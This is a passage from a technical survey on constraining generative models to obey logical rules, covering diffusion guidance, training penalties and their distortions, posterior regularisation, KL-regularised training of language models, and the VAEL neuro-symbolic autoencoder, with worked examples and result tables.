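Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues (2026) derived the correct weights in *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models*. For two attributes that exclude each other, the push towards each is weighted in proportion to the current probability that the finished sample will have it. If a half-formed image has a 0.45 probability of ending up red and a 0.05 probability of ending up yellow, the red push gets 90% of the weight and the yellow push gets 10%. For "not A", the push away from A is multiplied by p/(1 − p), where p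 is the probability of A, so it is strong only if A is likely.

These formulas are exact if, given the current noisy sample, the parts of every "and" are independent and the parts of every "or" are independent or mutually exclusive. These conditions resemble those for the circuits used to compute the semantic loss, and any rule about independent attributes can be rewritten to meet them.

The two recipes are identical for "and", and both gave 80.4% valid samples on coloured handwritten digits. The new weights raised validity from 77.0% to 98.0% for an "or" of exclusive attributes, and from 75.2% to 94.4% for random formulas with five "and" or "or" operators. The fixed weights did slightly better for "not" (99.5% against 96.5%), but reduced variety much more as guidance became stronger. Alesiani and colleagues warn that errors in the estimated probabilities can grow large, especially in p/(1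 − p).

Flow models need separate treatment because they learn velocities instead of scores. *Logical Guidance of Stochastic Interpolants* (Gerhartz, Alesiani and colleagues, 2026) shows that "not" and "exclusive or" still combine exactly, but "and" generally does not unless the path from start to finish adds Gaussian noise in the usual way.

### The predicted-average problem

A training penalty must act on something the network computes, usually its prediction of the clean sample from a noisy one. However, many clean samples could have led to the same noisy one, and the best prediction under the usual squared-error loss is their average, which can be invalid even when all of those samples are valid.

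Suppose the data consist of the points −1 and 1 in equal numbers, and the rule is |x| ≥ 1. A noisy value of 0 is equally likely to have come from either point, so the correct prediction is 0, which breaks the rule although both points obey it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the noisy value is 0.3, the clean value was 1 with probability 0.65, and the correct prediction is the probability-weighted mean of the two points, 0.29. The penalty max(0, 1 − |x|) is then 0.71 even for a perfect network. Adding the square of this penalty to the squared error, with equal weight, moves the best prediction from 0.29 to 0.65, as if the clean value were 1 with probability 0.82. If one group were larger, as in the 61:39 mix of the two switches, this overconfidence would pull samples towards the larger group even when the input was almost pure noise.

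The opposite error is also possible. If the rule were |x| ≤ 0.5, both data points would break it, but their average would satisfy it. The problem disappears for linear equations because an average of solutions is itself a solution, as *Generating Physical Dynamics under Priors* (2024) points out. It also shrinks as the noise falls, since fewer clean samples remain possible. Several methods therefore give the penalty little weight at high noise.

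Researchers call this mismatch Jensen's gap. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2025), in *Physics-Informed Distillation of Diffusion Models for PDE-Constrained Generation*, isolated it in a test where the exact score is known, which ruled out training errors. The data formed two groups, one with a second coordinate of exactly −1 and the other with a second coordinate of exactly 1. Guidance through the predicted average reproduced the unconstrained first coordinate well but missed the required values of the second. In a fluid-flow problem, adding the penalty during training also raised the ordinary diffusion loss, a sign that the model fitted the data less well.

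Their remedy is to train the diffusion model without a penalty and let it generate finished samples. A second network then learns to turn the same noise into the same samples in one step. The penalty applies to this second network's output, which is an actual sample rather than an average. *Physics vs Distributions* (2025) describes a compromise for flow models that takes less computation. It runs a few sampling steps ahead to get a better prediction, then checks the rule on that prediction.

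### Valid samples in the wrong places

A penalty on the prediction can also distort the distribution when the predictions are nearly right. *Characterizing and Mitigating Distributional Bias in Physics-Informed Generative Models* (Bien, Darouich and colleagues, 2026) traces this to differences in how heavily a small error is penalised. Suppose two valid points are 0.5 apart and a network's predictions are off by about 0.1. Near the first point, the violation is ten times the error, and near the second it equals the error. With a squared penalty and a weight of 1, the penalty is about 1 near the first point and 0.01 near the second. Moving a prediction from the first point to the second adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the ordinary loss but reduces the penalty by 0.99, so training favours the second point even when the first is correct.

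In one experiment, the data were points spread evenly around a circle, and the penalty was much steeper on one side than the other. Samples left the steep side as the penalty weight rose, but not when the slope was the same everywhere. In a ten-dimensional experiment, the rule allowed a whole sphere but the data occupied only one circle on it, and samples drifted off the circle to valid points where there were no data.

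Their alternative, the anchored loss, measures how sensitive the rule is at the training example and weights the prediction error accordingly, so moving the prediction elsewhere no longer lowers the weight on errors. The clearest comparison involved transition states, the unstable arrangements of atoms halfway through a chemical reaction. The penalty was the size of the forces on the atoms, which are zero at a transition state.

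| Training loss | Valid transition states | Median energy error (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 57.0% | 2.53 |
| With force penalty | 36.0% | 8.11 |
| With anchored loss | 60.0% | 2.36 |

Forces are also zero in a stable molecule, so the plain penalty cannot tell the two apart. This allows another form of shortcut satisfaction, although here the penalty did not lower the forces, and the largest force on an atom doubled. The anchored loss helps less when the rule is simple. For a linear equation, the two penalties are the same up to a constant, and both weakened the generated waves. Bien and colleagues also found that very large weights still smooth out sharp features, and they claim no guarantee for individual samples.

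### Training on complete runs

Training penalties usually act on real examples with noise added. At low noise these examples are nearly valid, so the penalty is close to zero. A sample generated from pure noise can pick up an error early and still have it at low noise, where the network has rarely been trained on invalid inputs. In *Integration Matters*, Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026) measured this gap between training and sampling. They then trained on complete sampling runs from pure noise, checking each finished sample and sending the gradient back through every step. Their method keeps the ordinary denoising loss and adds a correction at each step, and a small network learns how strong each correction is.

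The test data were simulated scenes of ten balls that bounce in a box and must not overlap or leave it. The last two columns compare the motion with the simulator's, which scores 1.

| Method | Overlap rate | Out-of-box rate | Largest jump between frames | Largest energy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 39.82% | 6.01% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Penalty on the prediction, fine-tuned | 29.15% | 6.40% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
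| Correction during sampling only | 0.00% | 0.00% | 3.1 | 99 |
| Training on complete runs | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Correction during sampling achieved perfect validity by making the balls jerk out of each other's way. Training on complete runs kept the motion smooth at almost the same validity. In road traffic prediction, the same method cut the rate of vehicles leaving the road from 9.03% to 0.30%. The spread of the predicted end positions also fell, from 2.75 to 1.91, about as much as with correction alone.

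The mismatch also affects puzzles. *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct* (2026) reports that standard sampling gives solutions that look plausible locally but break the rules. Each step normally carries over part of the current noisy sample, and dropping that part improved validity without retraining. The paper warns that doing the same for images could remove important detail. It also describes a training loss that teaches the network to recover valid answers from noised versions of its own predictions.

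### Rewarding a valid result

All the penalties so far need a gradient from the rule. The method in *Constraints-Guided Diffusion Reasoner for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) only needs to check whether the finished sample is correct. Its model fills in puzzles by removing noise from the unknown cells in 20 steps while the given cells stay fixed. The model is first trained on solved puzzles in the ordinary way. It is then trained with reinforcement learning, which treats each denoising step as a decision and gives the finished answer a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails.

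For each puzzle, the model makes 64 to 256 attempts, with more for harder puzzles. Training scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 16 of 64 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.7 and each failure −0.6. Training then makes the steps that led to successes more likely and the others less likely, but limits how far the probabilities can move in one update.

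Despite its name, the reward checks the logical rules only when a puzzle can have several solutions. If there is a single solution, the program compares the answer with that known solution, so the reward carries the same information as an ordinary label. The table shows the share of test puzzles solved, with ordinary training on the full dataset as the comparison.

| Puzzles | Ordinary training | With reinforcement learning |
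|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, about 34 clues | 82.82% | 97.79% |
| Sudoku, 17 clues | 9.48% | 18.25% |
| Sudoku with several solutions | 97.20% | 100% |
| Maze, 20 × 20 | 58.35% | 100% |

Part of the gain comes from less overfitting. On the first Sudoku set, the model with ordinary training solved 99.30% of the training puzzles but only 82.82% of new ones. When a puzzle has several solutions, every valid grid earns the same reward. The researchers did not report how varied the answers were. Diffusion over symbols can in principle represent several linked answers at once, so van Krieken and colleagues proposed it as a response to the independence problem (see the section on why outputs still break the rule).

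The model did not learn to solve Sudoku in general. After training on puzzles with about 34 clues, it solved 99% of another set with a similar number of clues, but 23.6% of puzzles with several solutions and 0.02% of puzzles with 17 clues, although the rules are the same in every set. A maze model trained on 10 × 10 grids solved 52% of 20 × 20 mazes, up from 13% before reinforcement learning.

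## Posterior regularisation

The penalties described so far act on the model directly. Posterior regularisation first computes a corrected distribution, which obeys the rule better than the model does but stays as close to the model as possible, and then trains the model towards it. The correction preserves the relative probabilities of valid outputs. This is useful because the semantic loss, used alone, tends to push a model towards a single valid output, but the benefit depends on the model being able to reproduce the corrected distribution.

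### Rules about averages

*Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) is the standard account, and comes from computational linguistics. It applies the method to models with hidden, or latent, variables. One of its examples is a model that labels each word of a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, with few or no labelled sentences to learn from. The words are visible and the labels are latent. The posterior is the model's probability distribution over the possible label sequences for a sentence, given its words. Training on words alone does not ensure that the labels match a linguist's categories, so the researchers add the knowledge that every sentence has at least one verb.

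The rule that a sentence must contain a verb applies only on average, which is the weakest kind of consistency described in the first section. The expected number of verbs under the posterior must be at least one, but a particular labelling may have none.

The constraint is imposed only on average because this keeps the computation fast. Each label in the model depends only on the label before it, so running totals are enough to process a sentence. To require a verb in every labelling, the model would also have to track whether a verb had occurred elsewhere in the sentence. The expected number of verbs is a simple sum over positions, and the corrected distribution has the same chain structure as the original. In another task, matching words between a sentence and its translation, requiring every match to be one-to-one leads to a #P-complete sum. The averaged version, in which each word has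 at most one expected partner, is easy to compute.

The training algorithm modifies expectation-maximisation, the usual method for models with latent variables. Expectation-maximisation alternates between an E-step, which computes the posterior over the latent variables under the current model, and an M-step, which refits the model as if the latent variables had those probabilities. Posterior regularisation changes only the E-step. Among all distributions q that satisfy the constraints, it picks the one with the smallest KL(q ‖ p), where p is the model's posterior, and the M-step then uses q in place of p. The objective is the log-likelihood of the data minus this divergence. Ganchev and colleagues prove that no round of the algorithm can lower the objective, although training can still stop at a local optimum.

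If constraints contradict one another, no q satisfies them all. The method therefore allows some violation, called slack. One can either cap the total violation or add a penalty proportional to it. For every cap, there is a penalty weight that gives the same trained model.

One experiment trained parsers for Bulgarian and Spanish without any parsed sentences in those languages. A dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on. The team took texts with English translations, parsed the English automatically, and copied the links to the matching words. Parsers and word matching both make mistakes, so the constraint required only that, on average, 90% of the copied links in a sentence be present. The table shows the share of words that a generative parser linked correctly.

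| Training | Bulgarian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| No copied links (best result) | 55.4% | 41.7% |
| Copied links, completed at random into full trees | 66.5% | 68.2% |
| Copied links as a constraint | 67.8% | 69.5% |

Most of the gain came from the copied links. Posterior regularisation added 1.3 percentage points in each language, and about three with a more flexible parser trained to predict the links directly.

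The trained model can still break the constraints when it is applied to new sentences. Ganchev and colleagues suggest recomputing q at prediction time, which always improved their word alignments. Their parsers could not use this step because the new sentences had no English translations.

### Deriving the corrected distribution

Suppose a function f(x) scores how well an outcome x obeys the rule, and a weight α sets how much the score counts. The corrected distribution q minimises

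KL(q ‖ p) − α E_q[f],

where E_q[f] is the average score under q. The solution is

q*(x) = p(x) e^(αf(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ p(x) e^(αf(x)).

To see why, take logarithms, which gives ln p(x) = ln q*(x) − αf(x) + ln Z. Substituting this into the definition of KL(q ‖ p) turns the quantity above into

KL(q ‖ q*) − ln Z.

Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the minimum is at q = q*. Outcomes with equal scores get the same multiplier, so their relative proportions stay the same. Scassola and colleagues' correction for trained diffusion models, described in the previous section, targets a distribution of the same form.

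For the two switches, let f be 1 for valid outcomes and 0 for invalid ones. Posterior regularisation then multiplies the odds of a valid outcome by e^α.

| α | Validity | A only | B only | KL(q ‖ p), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the model) | 46% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 4.76 | 99% | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.78 |

The ratio of "A only" to "B only" is 61:39 in every row. One can also start from a required average, as Ganchev and colleagues do. If samples from q must be valid 99% of the time, the algorithm searches for the smallest α that achieves this, which is 4.76. If slack is allowed at a penalty of 2 per unit of violation, α cannot rise above 2, so only 86% of samples from q are valid.

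The limit of 0.78 nats is the semantic loss of the two-switch model, and the connection goes further. Let W be the model's valid mass. The best q has a total cost, counting its divergence from the model plus α times its share of invalid outcomes, of

−ln( W + (1 − W) e^(−α) ).

This is a softened semantic loss. At α = 2 it is 0.63, and it approaches −ln 0.46 ≈ 0.78 as α grows. Training the model towards q also follows the gradient of this loss, because q minimises the objective and small changes in q do not affect it to first order.

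### Why the model may still lose the mix

If training takes one small step towards q and then recomputes q from the changed model, this is gradient descent on the softened semantic loss, and the model again drifts towards one answer. To keep the mix of answers, the model must fit q fully before the next correction and be flexible enough to do so.

Two independent switches cannot match q exactly. With unlimited α, q is a 61:39 mix of "A only" and "B only", and the closest independent model, as the section on the semantic loss showed, is valid only 52% of the time. Among its valid samples, the mix is 71:29. The next correction preserves this mix, the next fit distorts it to 85:15, and the process ends with "A only" every time. A model that stores a separate probability for each outcome would match q exactly and stay at 61:39. At α = 2, its validity would be 86% after one round, 98% after two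 and 99.7% after three. In real training, the ordinary loss on the data counteracts both the drift and the rise in validity.

### Extending the method to deep generative models

GANs and many autoregressive models have no latent variables with a meaningful posterior. *Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) therefore applies the correction to the model's outputs, as in the two-switch example. It adds λ(KL(q ‖ p) − α E_q[f]) to the usual loss.

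An image generator has too many possible outputs to compute Z by summing over them, but importance sampling can estimate it. The method draws samples from the model, estimates Z as the average of e^(αf) over them, and gives each sample the weight e^(αf)/Z. With 100 samples from the switches and α = 2, each of the 46 valid samples gets a weight of 1.88 and each of the 54 invalid ones a weight of 0.25, so the valid samples account for 86% of the total. The M-step then raises the model's log-probability of each sample in proportion to its weight. This weighted estimate is slightly biased, but the bias disappears as the number of samples grows. The method also needs valid samples, and if the model produces one only once in 10,000 attempts, most batches contain none to reinforce.

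Hu and colleagues also noticed that reinforcement learning uses the same formula. In reinforcement learning, a program called a policy chooses actions and receives a numerical reward for each, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Several methods add a KL penalty that keeps the new policy close to the old one. These methods have the objective above, with the old policy as p, the new policy as q and the reward as f. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) gives the same derivation for language models, showing that maximising reward minus a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from a reweighted version of the original model.

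### Learning the rule itself

The link to reinforcement learning suggested a way to learn f when the user can specify only part of it. A user might require that the head and legs be in the right places in images of people, but cannot write a rule for recognising a head from pixels. A neural network can learn to recognise one.

The obvious approach is to adjust f so that samples from q score higher. This teaches f to approve whatever the model already produces, including its mistakes. (LTN-GAN's trainable predicates carry a similar risk.) Hu and colleagues instead use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of expert behaviour. They treat the real data as samples from q and adjust f to make the data as probable as possible under q. The gradient is

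α × (average gradient of f on real data − average gradient of f on samples from q),

so the score rises on real examples and falls on the corrected model's samples. The role of f is then much like that of a GAN's discriminator. If the generated samples come from p instead of q, f becomes an ordinary discriminator whose architecture contains some knowledge of the problem.

### For GANs, the method reduces to a penalty

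The M-step requires the model's probability for a given sample, which a GAN cannot compute. For such models, Hu and colleagues reverse the order of the divergence and minimise KL(p_new ‖ q). Since q is the current model p reweighted by e^(αf), this equals

KL(p_new ‖ p) − α E_new[f] + ln Z.

Training starts from p_new = p, where the first term is at its minimum and so has zero gradient. The last term does not depend on p_new, so the first update depends only on −α E_new[f], which is a plain penalty on samples that score badly.

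For GANs, the auxiliary distribution therefore influences the generator only through learning f. The property that made q attractive is also lost. For the switches, the average of f is the valid mass, and raising it pushes the model in the same direction as the semantic loss. Only the adversarial part of training preserves the variety of outputs.

### The two experiments

In the first experiment, the model received a photograph of a person and a target pose, and had to generate an image of the same person in that pose. Each example came from a fashion collection and included a real photograph of the person in the target pose. The rule compared body parts. A network labelled each pixel as head, leg and so on, and f measured how well the generated image's labels matched those of the real one. The team pretrained this network on another dataset, then either froze it or continued training it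 with the method above. Similarity is SSIM, a standard measure of how closely an image resembles the real one, with 1 for a perfect match. Annotators also ranked the images from three of the models on 200 test cases.

| Model | Similarity | Ranked best |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.676 | 3% |
| Fixed rule | 0.679 | 12% |
| Learned rule, trained as a GAN discriminator | 0.716 | not ranked |
| Learned rule, full method | 0.727 | 77% |

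The fixed rule made almost no difference to similarity. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the pretraining data, which did not match the fashion photographs. The Mario reachability predictor had a similar weakness. Most of the gain came from letting the rule adapt. Adapting it as in an ordinary GAN raised similarity by 0.040 over the base model, and using samples from q added another 0.011. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the 0.011 gain may be noise. Two earlier systems built specifically for this task scored 0.747 and 0.762, though on different test sets.

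The second experiment filled gaps in sentences from film reviews. The base model was an autoregressive network, so the method applied in its original form. The rule was another network, which estimated how easily one could recover the missing text from the generated sentence.

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Ranked best |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.30 | 19% |
| With an ordinary discriminator | 30.01 | 20% |
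| Rule trained to approve the model's own samples | 31.27 | 15% |
| Learned rule, full method | 28.69 | 24% |

In the third row, the obvious approach made the model worse than having no rule, which supports the warning about it. The full method improved perplexity by about 5%.

Both rules compare the output with a known correct answer instead of stating a condition that a sample either satisfies or breaks, so neither experiment measures validity. The image generator also gives a single output for each photograph and pose, so its experiment could not reveal a loss of variety. Hu and others had applied posterior regularisation to explicit logical rules in a 2016 paper, but for classifiers rather than generative models.

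### Counting and placing objects in a picture

The original method computes a separate q for every training example, which is slow for large datasets. A VAE's encoder already approximates the posterior over its latent variables, so *Multi-object Generation with Amortized Structural Regularization* (Xu, Li et al., 2019) uses the encoder to produce q for all images. It adds a penalty, max(0, F), for each constraint, where F is positive if the encoder's distribution breaks the constraint. Training maximises the usual VAE objective minus these penalties. This is again a penalty method, but the penalties apply to the model's latent description of an image instead of the image itself.

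They started from Attend-Infer-Repeat (AIR), which describes an image as a list of objects, each with a position, a size and an appearance. They also built a version that could learn how objects depend on one another. In the first test, each image contained one of two possible numbers of handwritten digits. The constraint required the encoder to report one of these two counts for each image, and to report both equally often across the dataset. Without the second requirement, an encoder could have satisfied the constraint by always reporting the same allowed count. The table shows how often each model inferred the right count.

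| Digits per image | AIR | AIR with learned dependencies | With the constraint as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 81% | 48% | 96% |
| 1 or 4 | 48% | 50% | 96% |
| 2 or 4 | 55% | 0% | 98% |

The middle column is consistent with a model that treats every image as a single object. Its decoder could draw the whole picture at once, so separating the digits was unnecessary. Making the model more flexible worsened this problem, and the constraint removed it.

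The second test required that objects not overlap. Penalising overlap alone again led to shortcut satisfaction, with the model drawing one huge box around the whole image and several tiny boxes at the edge or outside it. Xu, Li and colleagues had to add rules that boxes stay within the image, have a plausible size and are all similar in size. With these rules, the average overlap between inferred and true boxes (1 is perfect) rose from 0.25 for AIR to 0.67 on digits, and from 0.13 to 0.61 on simple shapes.

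Training was unstable for all the models, with and without constraints, and the results are averages of three runs. All these figures measure how well the encoder interprets existing images. The evidence that objects no longer overlap in newly generated images consists of sample pictures.

### Controlling which facts a sentence mentions

Li and Rush (2020), in *Posterior Control of Blackbox Generation*, applied the same combination to text. Their model turns a table of facts, such as a restaurant's name, type, rating and location, into a sentence. Alongside each word it generates a hidden label, the control state, that shows which field of the table the word describes. A user can then choose a sequence of labels and have the model write a sentence that follows it.

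The training data contain no such labels, so Li and Rush look for phrases in the sentence that also appear in the table. If "coffee shop" is the value of the "type" field, the phrase should probably have the "type" label. Three penalties encourage matching phrases to have the label of their field, other phrases not to have it, and each field in the table to occur once. The penalties apply to an auxiliary distribution over whole sequences of labels. This distribution has a chain structure like the one in Ganchev and colleagues' models, so the penalties can be computed exactly. The text generator can be any autoregressive network.

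The table compares this with two variants on a restaurant dataset of about 50,000 examples. BLEU measures word overlap with human-written sentences, and the fields column shows how much of the input table's content the labelled phrases covered.

| Training | BLEU (validation set) | Fields covered |
|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 69.10 | not reported |
| Labels fixed in advance by text matching | 69.36 | 83.3% |
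| Penalties | 72.93 | 100% |

The fixed labels did worse partly because text matching makes mistakes. For example, when two fields have the same value, the fixed label is often wrong, but the penalty lets the model choose a different one. An ordinary network without control states scored 70.81. On the separate test set, the penalised model's lead over that network was smaller (67.12 against 66.34), and a more specialised system scored 68.60.

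A sentence can be false even when every word with a field label matches the table. One published example reads "Clare Hall is a 5 star coffee shop near to Clowns", but in the table Clowns is the coffee shop and Clare Hall is the landmark. Li and Rush acknowledge that text matching also misses paraphrases, such as "cheap" for a price below ten dollars.

### Language models and the filtered distribution

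Since 2024, researchers have trained large language models towards the same kind of reweighted distribution. In the usual set-up, a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and a KL penalty with weight β keeps the model near the original, or base, model. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, build on an earlier proof that this is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from

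base(y) × e^(v(y)/β) / Z,

where v(y) is the reward for answer y. This is Hu and colleagues' q with α = 1/β. As β approaches zero, it becomes the base model with all wrong answers filtered out and the proportions of the right ones preserved. The reference is also frozen, so the target does not shift as the model changes, unlike in the two-switch loop above.

Trained models often become repetitive even when the target preserves variety. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute this to the order of the arguments in the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(model ‖ target), which penalises a model heavily for producing anything the target excludes, but only mildly for ignoring part of what the target includes. The opposite order, KL(target ‖ model), penalises omissions heavily and tolerates some invalid output.

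The order of the KL arguments can matter a lot, as in the independent-switch example. With the filtered 61:39 mix as the target, minimising KL(target ‖ model) gives the model computed above, which keeps both answers and is valid 52% of the time. KL(model ‖ target) is infinite for any model that ever breaks the rule, so the only candidates are always answering "A only" (0.50 nats) and always answering "B only" (0.94 nats). Minimising it therefore selects "A only", which gives 100% validity but no variety. A fully flexible model would reach the 61:39 target with either order.

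Kruszewski and colleagues therefore use a family of divergences that runs from one order to the other, set by a parameter from 0 (avoid omissions) to 1 (avoid errors). They applied it to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They trained the model on about 10,000 theorems and tested it on 200 others. Variety matters because the model may be able to find only a few proofs of a hard theorem, and one success among many attempts is enough.

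The model trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, was much better than the base model on a single attempt, but the base model had overtaken it by 16 attempts per theorem. GRPO made many theorems of medium difficulty easy, but it made some hard theorems unsolvable within 256 attempts. On one theorem examined, its 16 attempts were identical. With the new method's setting at 0.25, the model solved more theorems in 256 attempts than any other model tested and was still considerably better than the base model on a single attempt. Only three theorems became unsolvable. With the setting close to 1, it matched the reinforcement learning methods on single attempts. The evidence covers only one model and one task. Kruszewski and colleagues also leave open whether variety in the attempts is lost because the network cannot represent the target or because of the path that training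 takes.

### Other choices of target

Other methods differ mainly in their target distribution. *DISA* (2026) reweights the base model by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β plays the role of α, and estimates the target by importance sampling from a fixed set of answers. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same kind of target for diffusion language models and avoids KL(model ‖ target) for the reason Kruszewski and colleagues give.

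*GFlowRL* (2026) leaves the base model out of the formula, so answers with equal rewards should be equally likely. For the switches, this gives a 50:50 mix instead of 61:39. This may help find many different solutions, but it does not preserve fidelity to the data. The paper also minimises KL(model ‖ target), arguing that this encourages the model to cover every kind of high-reward answer in proportion to its reward. That is true at the exact minimum for a flexible enough model. The disagreement with Kruszewski and colleagues is about what happens before training reaches that minimum.

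*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) shows that ordinary reinforcement learning has an implicit target even without a penalty for leaving the base model. Each ideal update multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor, which preserves their relative proportions. But the target depends on the current model and changes after each update, so any distortion in one update carries over into the next target, as it did when the switches drifted from 61:39 to 71:29 and then 85:15.

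*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet et al., 2024) proves that a language model cannot, in general, represent the filtered distribution, assuming that P ≠ NP, the widely held conjecture that some puzzles are easy to check but hard to solve. For example, a base model might write out such a puzzle followed by an attempted solution, under a rule that the solution must be correct. The filtered distribution then contains only puzzles that have a solution. A model that generated this distribution word by word would give only solvable puzzles a non-zero probability, so anyone could test whether a puzzle is solvable by reading off its probability.

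Fine-tuning also never reduces any word's probability to exactly zero, so some chance of an invalid output always remains. Kim and colleagues therefore train a model to approximate the filtered distribution and then discard its invalid outputs. The section on layers and filters covers this type of method.

### Balancing what a model produces

Recent work on large models also uses constraints on averages, as Ganchev and colleagues did. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, correct models whose samples have the wrong statistics, for example too many lions among pictures of wild animals. The closest distribution with the right averages is again the base model times an exponential, with one multiplier per constraint. They tried two ways to reach it. The first estimates the multipliers from samples of the base model, then trains towards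 the resulting distribution. The second avoids the multipliers by minimising the squared gap between the actual and required averages, plus a KL penalty for departing from the base model.

The second way was more robust in tests on a simple mixture, handling up to 1,000 constraints at once, while the first usually failed above 30 because no set of multipliers could fit the samples. Both had difficulty with rare outcomes. When the goal was to halve an outcome's frequency, training with 100 samples per step removed 80–90% of the error if the outcome had a probability of 1%, but only about half if it had a probability of 0.1%. However, both could raise an outcome's probability from 0.1% to 80%, which is closer to what a validity rule requires.

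About 36% of the wild animals generated by an image model with 463 million parameters were lions, and less than 7% were foxes or wolves. The goal was equal shares for six species. The second method reduced the distance from equal shares from 0.306 to 0.101, where 0 is perfect balance. It also worsened the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of image quality on which lower is better, from 15.9 to 21.0. About 8% of the pictures now showed animals from outside the wildlife category, and others blended several species.

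The team also fine-tuned Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to write children's stories with an equal split between men and women in each profession. Before training, only 18% of the lawyers in its stories were women. Training reduced the imbalance in the professions it covered. Of six professions left out of training, four became significantly more balanced and two became less so.

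## Symbolic variables in the latent space

Posterior regularisation shapes a model's latent variables during training, but the trained model can still break the rule. Another approach gives some latent variables explicit meanings, such as "the left digit is 3", and uses a logic program to exclude combinations that break the rule. A decoder then turns the chosen combination into an output. For the two switches, the model would sample "A" 61% of the time and "B" 39% of the time, then turn on the matching switch, so every output would be valid.

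For switches, the last step is trivial. For pictures, it needs a neural network, which can draw something other than what the symbols specify.

### VAEL: a logic program inside an autoencoder

*VAEL* (Misino, Marra and Sansone, 2022) combines a variational autoencoder with ProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming language. A ProbLog program contains facts, each with a probability of being true, and if-then rules that derive further statements from them. A possible world is one choice of truth values for all the facts, together with everything that follows from it. The choices are independent, so the probability of a world is the product of their probabilities. A choice can also have more than two options, such as the ten digits.

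VAEL generates an image in four steps:

1. Draw a random latent vector from the prior. One part of it is symbolic and the other part is subsymbolic.
2. A small network turns the symbolic part into probabilities for the facts. For an image of two digits, these are ten probabilities for the left digit and ten for the right.
3. ProbLog draws a possible world from these probabilities. If the user has set a condition, it draws only from worlds that meet it.
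4. The decoder receives the world and the subsymbolic part, which covers what the logic ignores, such as handwriting style, and produces the image.

The main training data were images of two handwritten digits side by side, and the only label was the sum. Training maximises

ln p(image | latent variables) + ln P(label) − KL(encoder ‖ prior),

with the first two terms averaged over the encoder's latent values. The first and last terms are those of an ordinary VAE. For the middle term, the encoder reads the image, the small network turns the result into digit probabilities, and ProbLog adds up the probabilities of all worlds with the right sum. This is weighted model counting again, and the negative of the term is a semantic loss on the latent symbols. The rule, "the two digits add up to the label", changes from image to image.

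### Two digits with a given sum

Suppose the label is 3, so four of the 100 pairs of digits are possible. Suppose also that the network gives the left digit the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and the right digit the same values with probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Left, right | Probability | Probability if the sum is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 2.6% |
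| 1, 2 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 78.9% |
| 2, 1 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 15.8% |
| 3, 0 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 2.6% |

The total is 0.38, so the loss for this image is −ln 0.38 ≈ 0.97. Reducing this loss alone would increasingly favour the most likely pair, as with the switches. The reconstruction term counteracts this, because the decoder needs symbols that describe the actual image.

The last column applies when a user asks for a new image whose digits add up to 3. ProbLog gives the other 96 pairs probability zero and rescales the probabilities of these four, keeping their relative proportions. If all digits had been equally likely, each of the four would have a probability of 25%.

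The proportions are preserved only for a given latent vector. VAEL draws the vector before applying the condition, so a vector that makes a sum of 3 very unlikely counts as much as one that makes it likely. Suppose half of all vectors give this sum a probability of 0.38 and the other half 0.02. Under the exact conditional distribution, 95% of samples would come from the first half, but with VAEL only 50% do. The symbols always add up to 3, but the mix of pairs can differ from the one the model learned.

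### Accuracy with much and little data

Misino and colleagues compared VAEL with CCVAE, an autoencoder that ties its latent variables directly to the label. CCVAE can represent "the sum is 5" but has no separate place for "2 and 3". The second dataset showed two consecutive states of a game in which Mario moves one step on a 3-by-3 grid, and the label was the direction of the move. For generated images, the researchers used a separate classifier to identify the digits or positions and checked the result against the label generated with the image.

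| Data | Model | Correct label for a real image | Generated image matches its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | CCVAE | 52.8% | 51.4% |
| Two digits | VAEL | 84.8% | 79.2% |
| Mario | CCVAE | 100% | 0% |
| Mario | VAEL | 97.7% | 81.4% |

CCVAE left Mario out of its images, where he covers only a few pixels. VAEL's 81.4% has a spread of ±30 percentage points over repeated trials, so some runs must have scored much lower.

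VAEL's advantage was larger with little data. With ten training images for each pair of digits, or 1,000 in total, it labelled 44.5% of real images correctly, and 41.5% of its generated images matched their labels. With ten times as many images, CCVAE reached 12.1% and 28.4%. In a simpler version with only the digits 0, 1 and 2, CCVAE needed about 2,500 images per pair to match what VAEL achieved with ten. The advantage comes mostly from the definition of addition in VAEL's program, whereas CCVAE has to learn from examples that a picture of 1 and 4 has the same label as a picture of 2 and 3.

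### Changing the program after training

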